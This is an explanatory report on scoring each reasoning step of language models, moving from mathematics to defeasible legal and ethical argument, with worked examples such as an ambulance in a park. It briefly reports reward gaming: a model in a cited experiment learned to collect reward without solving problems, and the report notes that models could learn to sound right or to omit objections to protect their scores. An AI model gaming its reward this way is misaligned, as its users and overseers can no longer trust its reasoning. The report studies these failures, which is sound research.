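# Step-level supervision of informal reasoning in law, policy and ethics

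## What step-level supervision is and what it requires of a step

Step-level supervision, also called process supervision, means training an AI model, or choosing among its answers, by scoring each step of its reasoning instead of only its final answer. It applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which handle hard questions by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers developed the method on school and competition mathematics from 2022 onwards. In that setting, a step is either right or wrong, and there is usually an official answer (a keyed answer) to check the result against.

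Legal, policy and ethical reasoning also proceeds in steps, but most of these steps are defeasible, meaning that each gives a good reason for its conclusion but a further fact or argument can overturn it. Nobody has settled whether people or machines can score such steps well enough to train a model on the scores. Mathematics is a good place to start because conditions there have strongly favored the method, and it is easy to see what the method requires of a step.

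### One solution scored two ways

Suppose tickets cost 12 euros each and a group of five gets 10 euros off the total. The group should pay 50 euros. A model produces this solution:

| Step | Text | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five tickets at 12 euros cost 60 euros. | 1 (right) |
| 2 | Taking off the discount leaves 40 euros. | 0 (wrong) |
| 3 | So the group pays 40 euros. | 0, or no label |

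Outcome supervision compares the final answer of 40 with the answer key's 50 and gives the whole solution a single score of 0. Step-level supervision scores the multiplication 1 and the subtraction 0, so the training signal also includes the location of the error.

Outcome and step supervision can also disagree. Another solution might put the cost of five tickets at 50 euros, treat the discount as already included, and conclude that the group pays 50. Outcome supervision gives it full marks despite the faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens on grade-school word problems. Among models trained only on whether the final answer was right, with no human-written solutions to imitate, the best had a faulty step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer. For the best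 model trained on step feedback, the figure was 3.8%. The two kinds of training produced nearly the same final-answer accuracy.

In practice, a second model, the reward model, does the scoring. An outcome reward model takes the question and the whole solution and returns one estimated probability that the final answer is right. The steps are part of its input, but its training labels depend only on the final answer. A process reward model returns a probability after every step. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reduces the difference to two questions, whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning steps are sound.

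### The step loss and the first-error convention

Write $x$ for the question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the steps and $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for their labels, with $z_t = 1$ for a right step and $z_t = 0$ for a wrong one. Let $p_t$ be the probability of $z_t = 1$ that the process reward model assigns, given the question and the steps up to and including $y_t$. In the form used by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, the training loss for one solution is

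$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\Big[z_t \log p_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

where $T'$ is the position of the first wrong step, or $T$ if every step is right. This is a cross-entropy loss. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label the step actually has. If the reward model gives the ticket multiplication 0.95 and the faulty subtraction 0.30, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.36, and the loss is their average, about 0.20. Had it given the subtraction 0.90, that term alone would have been 2.30. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of solutions. The loss for an outcome reward model has the same shape, with one probability and one label for the whole solution.

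$p_t$ does not depend on anything written after step $t$. This is harmless in arithmetic, because no later step can make 60 minus 10 equal 40.

The sum stops at $T'$ because of the first-error convention, the rule that every step after the first wrong one also counts as wrong or goes unlabelled. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, adopt the convention because once a solution has gone wrong, it becomes unclear what "correct" means for the steps that follow. In the ticket solution, for example, step 3 follows from step 2 but is false. Uesato and colleagues had asked their annotators to mark only the first major mistake, and then labelled every step from that point on as incorrect. Their definition of a major mistake covered false statements and any step that a solver would have to undo before reaching the solution, so a true remark that led into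 a dead end could count as an error.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, kept the rule of stopping labelling at the first error and applied it on a larger scale. The team wanted a clean comparison with outcome supervision. Under this rule, both methods reveal that a bad solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only its location. The rule also limits the work of labelling.

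The convention of treating reasoning as broken from its first error onward does more harm as models improve, because current models often catch a slip and correct it a few lines later. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the convention with two probabilities for each step, the probability that it breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs reasoning already broken. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered results on all four of the paper's tests, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. The loss is modest, but it appeared in mathematics, where the convention ought to be safest.

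### Reducing the scores to one number, and using them

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. A process reward model scores each step of an answer, so the step scores must be combined into one, usually by taking their minimum, product or average. For step scores of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, the minimum is 0.30, the product is 0.17 and the average is 0.62.

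Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is right. This slightly penalizes long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.95 multiply to 0.60, although no single step looks doubtful. The choice made little difference on their test problems, where 78.2% were solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. Lee and colleagues likewise found only marginal differences among the minimum, product, average and last-step score. These results are reassuring, but every problem in these comparisons had a keyed answer.

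The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates solutions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of solution that were rewarded most. An outcome reward is given once, at the end, while step rewards are given after each step. One version of a step reward, set out in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Step rewards are most appealing on hard problems. GRPO, a common training method, rewards each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same question, so, as Gan and colleagues note, the model learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails. Step scores can still distinguish a solution that failed on its last line from one that failed on its first.

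Selection does not change the model, but reinforcement learning trains it towards whatever scores well, even where the scores are wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a much more reliable scorer.

### Where step labels come from

Step labels originally came from human annotators. For the dataset PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The labelers saw the final answer to each problem but no worked solution, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The body of the paper describes neutral steps as ambiguous, meaning that they are subtly misleading or are poor but valid suggestions. The labeling instructions in the appendix reserve the neutral label for steps that are correct and reasonable but make no progress. So even in this dataset, a label mixed whether a step is true with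 whether it helps. Counting neutral steps as right or as wrong changed the results by less than one percentage point.

Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. It has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and checks each final answer against the keyed answer. The step gets a "hard" label of 1 if any continuation reaches the keyed answer, or a "soft" label equal to the fraction that do. If six of eight continuations from the ticket multiplication arrive at 50 euros, its soft label is 0.75. On 160 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations. More continuations made them less accurate, because a model that tries often enough will sometimes recover from a bad step, which then gets a hard label of 1.

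That weakness follows from the definition. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that continuations estimate the chance of future success, whereas a step label should record whether the step is correct now. The two differ whenever a model reaches the right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one. The distinction also affects how best to combine step scores. For reward models trained on continuations, choosing answers by the last step's score worked better than using the product or minimum of the step scores, while the product and minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or AI judges.

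Sampled continuations also need a keyed answer to be checked against, because without one there are no matches to count. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, lists creative writing and open-ended question answering among the tasks without a deterministic check. Legal opinions and policy memos belong in the same group. One way around this in mathematics is Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each line of a proof, but law has no equivalent. *LeanPRM* (2026) grounds its step labels in Lean, and so covers open-ended proofs that do not end in a number.

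The third source of labels is AI judges, which are language models prompted to classify each step as correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar reward models on labels from each of the three sources and tested how well each model located the first error in a solution. The score, out of 100, balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Score for finding the first error | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 answers |
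|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Training on human labels gave clearly better results at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The order reverses in the last column, which covers picking correct answers, though the gaps are small. A reward model can be passable at picking correct answers but weak at spotting bad steps. The middle column, which covers finding errors, therefore matters more to anyone who wants sound reasoning and has no answer key.

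AI judges can label steps without an answer key. Gadetsky and colleagues built step labels from the probabilities a general-purpose language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, using neither human labels nor final answers. In choosing the best of eight answers, the resulting reward model scored 60.1%, matching the 60.0% of a model trained on PRM800K's human labels. This is the most encouraging result for subjects without answer keys, but with a large reservation, because the researchers needed an answer key to confirm that the method worked.

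### Agreement beyond chance

Whatever its source, a step label is only as reliable as the judgment behind it, and the usual test of that judgment is whether a second competent grader would agree. The raw percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of such agreement. In a sample of 1,152 PRM800K steps that *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) examined, 11.2% contained errors, so a grader who marked every step correct without reading any would match the official labels 88.8% of the time.

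Chance-corrected agreement removes what luck would produce. Suppose two graders mark 100 steps, each calls 80 of them correct, and they agree on 84. If each had scattered those 80 marks at random, both would say "correct" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the steps and both would say "wrong" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for an expected agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement achieved above chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

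$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.50$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The raw agreement rate here is 84%, even though each grader called 20 steps wrong and only 12 of those steps were the same. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and is defined as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with more than two graders, missing labels and graded scales. In this example, alpha is also 0.50.

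Even in grade-school arithmetic, two raters often disagreed about whether a solution contained an error. Uesato and colleagues had two raters check 200 right-answer solutions from each of ten models, and their published ranges allow a rough calculation of agreement. For one model trained on final answers, at least one rater found an error in 31.7% of the solutions, and both did in 7.9%. Raw agreement was therefore 76%, and kappa was about 0.25 if the raters flagged errors equally often. For the model with the fewest wrong answers, at least one rater found an error in 6.8% of the solutions, but they never both found one in the same solution. Raw agreement was 93%, and kappa, on the same assumption, was just below zero. These are hard cases because errors were few and the right final answers made them easier to miss, and the second kappa rests on only about fourteen flagged solutions.

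The researchers handled disagreement by filtering. Uesato and colleagues dropped about a fifth of their training data, removing annotators who had low agreement with others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, which requires that someone already know the right label.

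### Where step rewards stand in mathematics

Step-level supervision became well known through two results from 2023. Lightman and colleagues drew up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a version of GPT-4, and their process reward model was better at choosing among them than an outcome reward model or a majority vote. On 234 new science and mathematics exam questions, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model. Wang and colleagues used step rewards in reinforcement learning to raise a small model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using outcome rewards.

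Progress since then has come mainly from outcome rewards. Yang and colleagues credit the large gains in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning on outcomes that a program can check, such as a final number or the result of software tests. Improving on those gains with step rewards has been difficult. When Zhang and colleagues began building process reward models in the standard way, none of their first attempts chose better among eight answers than a majority vote. After they kept only the examples on which the AI judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the error was, their smaller model beat the vote by 1.4 points on average. They also found that several publicly released process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these models had in effect become outcome reward models.

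Reinforcement learning results from 2026 are similar. Gan and colleagues found that training a model on checked final answers alone brought its average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 63.0%. Adding rewards from a process reward model trained in the usual way on human step labels brought it to 59.0%, slightly below its starting score. Most of the other step-based methods they tried scored near or below 63%, and only their own, at 65.4%, was clearly better. Gadetsky and colleagues report that one small model gained about four points over training on checked answers when it trained on their label-free step rewards. When they trained a larger model using a reward model built from human labels, training collapsed within 50 iterations, as the model learned to collect reward without solving problems. These experiments used small open models, and the leading laboratories may do something different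 internally.

In mathematics, then, step rewards are a supplement, and they help only when the step scorer is very good. The case for them is weaker than it was in 2023, but this has little bearing on law or ethics, where there is often no answer that can be checked easily and reliably. Step-level supervision has the most to offer in these fields, although step labels are also hardest to obtain there. It would work there only if five conditions held.

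1. People divide the reasoning into the same steps. In mathematics formatting takes care of this. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line, and Lee and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. An essay on bail reform does not come with its inferences on separate lines.

2. A label means something definite when a grader gives it. The subtraction in the ticket problem is wrong whatever anyone writes next, whereas a sound step from a statute to a verdict may fail when someone produces an exception.

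3. Competent graders agree on the label, by more than chance would give them.

4. Step scores combine into the right verdict. The minimum and the product both treat a solution as a chain that breaks at its weakest link, while a case that rests on several separate reasons may survive the loss of one.

5. The scores stay informative once a model trains on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a process reward model which favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones can teach a model to sound right while it becomes less reliable, and in a field without keyed answers there may be no final check to expose it.

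## Steps that later reasons can overturn

A valid deduction stays valid when premises are added, a property logicians call monotonicity. Defeasible inference lacks this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its conclusion can be false even if all its premises are true.

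Pollock argues in *Defeasible Reasoning* that a reasoner can rationally give up the conclusion of a defeasible argument while keeping every premise, but cannot do this with a deduction. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a good reason to think that all swans are white. If they then learn of a black swan in Australia, they have to give up that belief, but the swans they saw earlier were still white. When a deduction ends in a falsehood, a grader can go back and find a false premise or an invalid step, whereas a defeasible argument may reach a false conclusion without any faulty step.

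The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought the word "defeasible" into philosophy in the late 1940s, in a paper that Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, calls perhaps the first clear statement of the idea. Two people can meet every condition in the standard definition of a contract, and a further circumstance can still defeat the claim that they have one. A decade later Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Legal theorists have tried the rule on all sorts of objects since, and Schlag (1999), in *No Vehicles in the Park*, mentions an ambulance among them. Suppose a hearing about an ambulance in the park produces three arguments, in this order:

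- **A:** An ambulance is a vehicle, so the rule bars it from the park.
- **B:** The ban does not apply in emergencies, and this ambulance was out on a call.
- **C:** There was no emergency, since the crew was fetching lunch.

### Two ways to defeat a step

A defeater is a reason that overturns a defeasible step, and Pollock distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the step's conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, which may still be true. The standard example of undercutting, from *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994), is an object that looks red. The red appearance is a good reason to think the object is red, but it stops being one if red lamps are shining on the object, even though the lamps are no evidence that it is some other color.

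B undercuts A. If B is right, an ambulance is still a vehicle, but being a vehicle is not enough to trigger the ban in this case. A rebuttal of A would give a separate reason for the opposite conclusion, such as a city order admitting hospital vehicles to all public land. C rebuts B's claim that the ambulance was out on a call. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) explains that argumentation theorists look for both kinds of defeater using critical questions, which are standard prompts for testing a familiar pattern of inference.

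The philosopher Stephen Toulmin included exceptions in his account of how arguments are structured. His book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) divides an argument into six parts. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains these parts using Toulmin's own example about a man called Harry.

| Part | Toulmin's example | The ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Datum (the fact offered) | Harry was born in Bermuda. | This ambulance is a vehicle. |
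| Warrant (the general rule that licenses the step) | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. | Vehicles generally may not enter the park. |
| Backing (why the warrant holds) | The nationality statutes | The park's by-law |
| Qualifier (how strong the step is) | Presumably | Presumably |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject. | The ambulance may not enter. |
| Rebuttal (when to set the warrant aside) | His parents were aliens, or he has become an American. | It is answering an emergency call. |

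Toulmin's terms differ from Pollock's. A Toulmin rebuttal can suspend the warrant, which Pollock would call undercutting.

Toulmin also distinguished a datum from the absence of a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates the presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not aliens only protects that presumption from one objection. By the same reasoning, omitting "and there was no emergency" does not make A incomplete. A grader who required that clause would have to require one for every other exception too, and Hart later argued that nobody can list the exceptions to a legal rule in advance.

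### Computing the ambulance's standing

Once people know which arguments attack which, they still need a rule for deciding which arguments survive. The best-known rule comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignores what the arguments say and keeps only a set of arguments $AR$ and the attacks between them:

$$AF = (AR, \text{attacks}), \qquad \text{attacks} \subseteq AR \times AR$$

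An argument is acceptable with respect to a set $S$, or defended by $S$, if for every argument that attacks it, some member of $S$ attacks the attacker. Let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that $S$ defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which $F(S) = S$. With finitely many arguments, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying $F$ until the set stops changing. The first pass collects the arguments that no argument attacks, the second adds the arguments that those defend, and so on.

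An argument's standing is "accepted" if it belongs to the grounded extension and "rejected" if an accepted argument attacks it. Otherwise it is undecided.

When A is the only argument, nothing attacks it, so $F(\varnothing) = \{A\}$ and A is accepted. If we add B, which attacks A, only B is free of attackers, so $F(\varnothing) = \{B\}$. Nothing in that set attacks B to defend A, so the computation stops with A rejected. If we then add C, which attacks B, the first pass gives $F(\varnothing) = \{C\}$. Since C attacks A's only attacker, the second pass gives $F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}$. A third pass changes nothing, so A is accepted again.

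| Arguments so far | Attacks | Grounded extension | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | {A} | accepted | | |
| A, B | B on A | {B} | rejected | accepted | |
| A, B, C | B on A, C on B | {A, C} | accepted | rejected | accepted |

A goes from accepted to rejected and back to accepted without any change to its wording, because its status depends only on which arguments attack which.

The first-error convention cannot represent the final standings of A, B and C, which are 1, 0 and 1, because it never allows a 1 after a 0. It would mark B as the first error and discard C, the argument that settled the matter. Labelling after the second argument would be worse, because A would be the first error and B, the objection that exposed the problem, would be discarded. The repair probability that Gan and colleagues introduced for mathematics does allow a 1 after a 0, but it treats B as an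 error that C corrects, even though B was a fair objection when it was raised.

A label of right or wrong also cannot represent a tie. Suppose the crew says it was on a call, a witness says it was buying sandwiches, and neither is more believable. B and C now attack each other, every argument has an attacker, and the grounded extension is empty. A is neither accepted nor rejected. Some theories of defeasible reasoning let the reasoner pick a side here. Pollock thinks this is a mistake because it confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. Picking at random is fine when choosing between two picnic sites, but a doctor who picks at random between two equally likely diseases may give a treatment that greatly worsens the disease the patient actually has.

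### Uncertain, vague and subjective steps

A defeasible step is not the same as an uncertain one. Someone who has multiplied two long numbers by hand may be unsure of the result, but if the multiplication is right, no further fact will make it wrong. They can address their doubt by checking the working again. Rechecking does not help with A, because facts that A does not mention could overturn it. A high probability does not guarantee standing either. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose. Pollock nevertheless denies that a holder may conclude that their ticket will lose, since the same reasoning applies to every ticket and one of them must win.

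Vagueness is a problem of wording. Hart asked whether bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles count as vehicles, and answered that a word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes vagueness from cases in which "our language does not fail us but our law does". In one old example, a surgeon operates on an injured person in the street, in a town that prohibits drawing blood in the streets. In the 1868 case *United States v. Kirby*, a law officer arrested a mail carrier despite a statute against obstructing the mail. The officer did obstruct the mail, but the Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to the arrest.

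Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, chose a less useful counterexample, a military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. A truck that cannot move may no longer be a vehicle, so the example mixes the two problems. The ambulance example avoids this because an ambulance that drove in is clearly a vehicle.

Two graders who accept the same attacks must arrive at the same standings in the table above, so the standings are not subjective in the sense of depending on a grader's tastes. Graders may well disagree, though, about whether an attack succeeds. For example, if the by-law does not mention emergencies, accepting B means that the judge must read an exception into it. Fuller thought that a judge should always look for the reasonable result. Schauer replies that a legal system may accept some bad results in order to keep judges and police officers from rewriting rules. Such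 a disagreement is about how a legal system should work, and both sides can give reasons.

### The argument against step labels

The ambulance suggests a general argument that step labels cannot work for defeasible reasoning:

1. A step's label is fixed by what precedes it.
2. A defeasible step's standing depends on what follows it.
3. So the label cannot be the step's standing.

The first premise describes how the method usually works in mathematics, where it loses nothing because deduction is monotonic, but it is not true of step labels in general. Only the reward model's probability $p_t$ is limited to the steps so far. The label $z_t$ it trains on can use any information, including later steps. *Math-Shepherd* derives its labels from sampled continuations, so they already depend on what comes later.

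The usual design does limit how well a reward model can predict such labels. Suppose that 100 training arguments begin with A, and that A ends up accepted in 60 and rejected in 40. If nothing before or in step A distinguishes the two groups, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 0.60, which matches the average even though each argument's label is either 1 or 0. This limit applies only while the argument is still being written. In best-of-N selection, every candidate answer is complete before it is scored, so a grader can read the later step C before judging A.

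The second premise is ambiguous because "what follows" can mean later sentences or further reasons, wherever they appear. Only the reasons matter to a step's standing. Pollock insists that the order in which someone produces arguments cannot affect which of them are defeated, and Dung's computation does not use the order. If the hearing had opened with the crew's lunch, A would have ended with the same standing.

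Further reasons can come from new information, such as a witness who saw the crew at a sandwich shop, or from thinking longer about information already in hand. Pollock calls reasoning "synchronically" defeasible when new information can overturn it and "diachronically" defeasible when further thought can. A law school problem with a fixed set of facts rules out new information, so one can define a step's ideal standing as the standing it would have after all possible reasoning from those facts. Pollock calls a conclusion warranted if it would survive all that reasoning, and justified if it has survived the reasoning done so far. Whether a step is warranted does not depend on what anyone writes next, so the second premise is false for this kind of standing.

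Nobody can compute warrant in general. A conclusion P is warranted only if logic alone does not prove that P is false. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can confirm in every case that such a proof does not exist. A reasoner that waited for confirmation before accepting P might wait forever. Pollock concludes that any capable reasoner, human or artificial, has to act on what is justified so far and expect to retract some of it. The limit on computing warrant is a worst-case result, and a dispute over a park by-law is unlikely to come near it. In practice, the obstacle is that a grader can seldom be sure that nobody will think of another objection.

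Schauer's objection to Hart is another reason to doubt the second premise. Hart held that every legal rule has an "unless" clause that stays open to new exceptions. Schauer agrees that common-law rules, which judges revise as they apply them, work this way, but he doesn't think all legal rules must. Where courts enforce the words of a statute even when the result is bad, a step that applies those words is much closer to a deduction. How much legal reasoning is defeasible therefore depends partly on the legal system, and a grader would need to know which system a model is reasoning in.

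The original conclusion holds only in a narrower form. If someone labels a step as it is written and never revises the label, that label cannot reliably record the step's final standing. There are three ways to respond, and each gives A, B and C different labels.

### Three labels for a defeasible step

| Label | What it records | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | Whether the step was justified when written | 1 | 1 | 1 |
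| Retrospective | The step's standing once the argument is complete | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Survival | The chance, when written, that the step will still stand at the end | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

**Licensed labels** record whether the reasoner was entitled to take a step, given the record so far. A gets a 1 because nobody had mentioned an emergency at that point. A step such as "the ambulance is white, so the rule bars it" gets a 0 whatever comes next, and is the closest equivalent here to an arithmetic mistake. This approach fits Toulmin's view that a critic has to judge an argument against the time and situation in which someone makes it. Licensed labels are also the easiest to fit into existing training, because a grader can assign them one step at a time and never has to revise them.

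However, perfect labels no longer imply a sound conclusion. If the crew was on a call, a model that wrote A and stopped would have every step marked correct and still reach the wrong result. Whether a step is licensed depends on what counts as the record. If the record is only the text the model has written, a model can protect its score by never raising an objection. If it includes the case file, or everything a competent lawyer would know, then A is unlicensed whenever the file mentions an emergency. That is a better standard, but the label then depends on how good the grader is at finding defeaters, and two graders will not always find the same ones.

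**Retrospective labels** record each step's standing once the argument is complete. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording AI agents' reasoning that could keep track of changes in that standing. Each record holds a claim, its warrant, the objections to it and a verdict. A revision adds a new verdict without erasing the old one, so A's record would read accepted, rejected, accepted. In the paper's main illustration, a system planning a flood rescue has only weak evidence for its prediction that a route will work. The system holds the plan back, sends a drone to check the route, and revises only the part of the plan that depended on it. The paper does not test whether the format improves reasoning.

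Relabelling every step after each addition would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 judgments for a 20-step argument, instead of 20. Labelling once at the end avoids this, but then reinforcement learning gets no reward until the argument is finished, so it can't guide the model while it writes. The choice of end point is also somewhat arbitrary, because someone may later add a fact that overturns A again, such as an emergency call that came over the radio while the crew was waiting for its sandwiches.

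The 0 for B is a more serious problem. A good legal opinion raises the best objection to its own conclusion and then answers it. Under retrospective labels the answered objection counts as a bad step, so a model trained on them would learn to leave objections out. One could avoid this by labelling "someone might object that the ambulance was on a call" as a useful move whether or not the objection succeeds. But that label records only whether the step helps, so it doesn't show whether later reasons overturn it.

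**Survival labels** treat a step's final standing as something to forecast. Suppose that half of all hearings like this one raise an emergency, that someone successfully answers the point in a fifth of those, and that nothing else ever comes up. Before anyone mentions an emergency, A's chance of standing at the end is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.60$$

Once B is on the record, A's chance of surviving drops to 0.20, and B's is 0.80. Adding C raises A's chance to 1. The forecast for A rises and falls with A's standing, but it can take intermediate values.

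This closely resembles a value estimate in reinforcement learning, which is the total reward a model can expect from its current position onward. If the reward is 1 when A stands at the end and 0 when it does not, the value estimate equals A's chance of surviving. One could measure it much as *Math-Shepherd* does, by generating many continuations in which opponents attack A and counting how often it survives. Without an answer key, a person or a model would have to decide which attacks succeed in each continuation, but Dung's rule could then determine whether A stands.

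Just as a value estimate depends on how the model behaves after a step, a survival label depends on who challenges the step. A weak argument scores well against opponents who do not know the exception that defeats it, and a strong one can score badly against opponents who are good at confusing a judge. Zhang and colleagues objected to sampled continuations on the grounds that future success is not the same as present correctness. Their objection applies here too, though with less force than in mathematics, because the present correctness of a defeasible step is exactly what is in dispute. Even so, a survival label does not measure whether the step was a good reason.

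Pollock argues that the strength of a reason does not behave like a probability. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people and is 99% sure of having recorded each answer correctly. If the possible errors are independent, the probability that all 100 records are right is only 0.37. Pollock thinks the pollster is still fully justified in reporting the totals. Some philosophers disagree and hold that a reasoner may not combine many well-supported premises without working out how probable the combination is. If Pollock is right, a survival label can be a perfectly accurate forecast of how a debate will end and still be a poor measure of how well the reasons support the conclusion.

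## How step scores combine into a verdict on an argument

Even if every step is labeled reliably, the verdict on the whole argument can depend on the rule that combines the labels. Suppose one answer's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and another's three steps all score 0.7. The first answer ranks higher if the scores are multiplied (0.41 to 0.34), but the second ranks higher if only the lowest score counts (0.7 to 0.5). *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing such rules, therefore treats the step scorer and the combining rule as separate parts of a system.

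Mathematics offers a principled case for using the lowest step score as the score for the whole argument. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for combining step scores. The maximum did poorly. Although the average did slightly better than the minimum, the researchers adopted the minimum, citing a "weakest link" principle, because one error invalidates a whole proof. But many legal and ethical arguments can still support their conclusions when one step fails.

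### Chains and converging reasons

Suppose the city fines the ambulance crew for driving into the park. To uphold the fine, the city must show that the ambulance crossed the park boundary, that this crew was driving, and that there was no emergency. This argument is a chain, because the fine can't be upheld if any one claim fails. The crew's lawyer answers with three converging reasons, each enough to cancel the fine by itself. The city missed the deadline for issuing the fine, the city never published the by-law, and the officer who signed the fine had no authority to do so.

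Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, divide what this report calls chains into serial arguments, where each claim supports the next, and linked arguments, where several claims support the conclusion only together. Step scores combine the same way in both, because both types of argument need every claim.

Now give each claim a 0.6 chance of being sound, and assume that the claims are independent.

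| Rule | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.216 | The chance that all three claims are sound |
| Minimum | Lowest of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | The score of the weakest claim |
| At least one | 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) | 0.936 | The chance that one or more claims are sound |

The city's case has a 0.216 chance of being sound and the lawyer's has a 0.936 chance, although their step scores are identical. The product of the scores is right for the city but understates the lawyer's chance by a factor of more than four. The minimum score, 0.6, is wrong for both. It would be right for both if the three claims were either all true or all false, for example because they all rested on the same disputed document.

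The usual rules also discourage an advocate from adding a weaker but genuine reason. Suppose the lawyer's argument about the deadline scores 0.9 and the one about the officer's authority scores 0.6. Giving both raises the chance that the fine should fall from 0.90 to 0.96, but it lowers the product to 0.54, the minimum to 0.6 and the average to 0.75. Under any of these rules, best-of-N selection would pick the brief with only the deadline argument, and reinforcement learning would teach a model to stop after its best point.

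Everyday language marks the difference between the two structures. *Convergent argumentation*, from the French language-research laboratory ICAR, gives the example of Peter, who will not come on Sunday because he has work, and besides, his car broke down. Repairing the car does not refute the argument, because Peter still has work. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) warns that a prosecutor who turns several reasons into a conjunction makes the case fragile, because the defense then needs to attack only the weakest. The same thesis also criticizes loose lists of reasons because they put too great a burden on the critic. That worry applies to the at-least-one rule, which gives an argument a higher score when it is padded with weak reasons. For example, ten independent reasons that each score 0.2 combine to 0.89.

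One compromise is to mark some steps as essential. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, describes a "gate-then-average" rule from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2. If any critical item scores 0, the whole scores 0. If every critical item passes, the score is the average of the non-critical items. This suits an argument with a chain of essential steps and some optional support, but a weaker second reason would still lower the average. *PPT-Eval* also found the rule too harsh, because it often gave a score of 0 to attempts that had made real progress.

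### Deciding which steps an argument needs

A grader could instead diagram each argument first, then use the product for chains and the at-least-one rule for converging reasons. A murder case in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (Prakken, 2005) shows how much the verdict would depend on the diagram. The question is whether the suspect was in a house at 4:45, when the murder took place there. Two witnesses saw the suspect enter at 4:30, and a third saw the suspect leave at 5:00.

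Suppose each witness has an independent 0.6 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of the two who saw the entry is right is 0.84. If the argument needs both the entry and the exit, its score is 0.84 × 0.6, or about 0.50. Prakken's formal analysis treats the entry and the exit as separate reasons, because someone who enters at 4:30 or leaves at 5:00 was presumably there at 4:45. On that reading, one accurate witness is enough, and the score is 0.936. Both readings are reasonable, but they give very different probabilities that the suspect was there.

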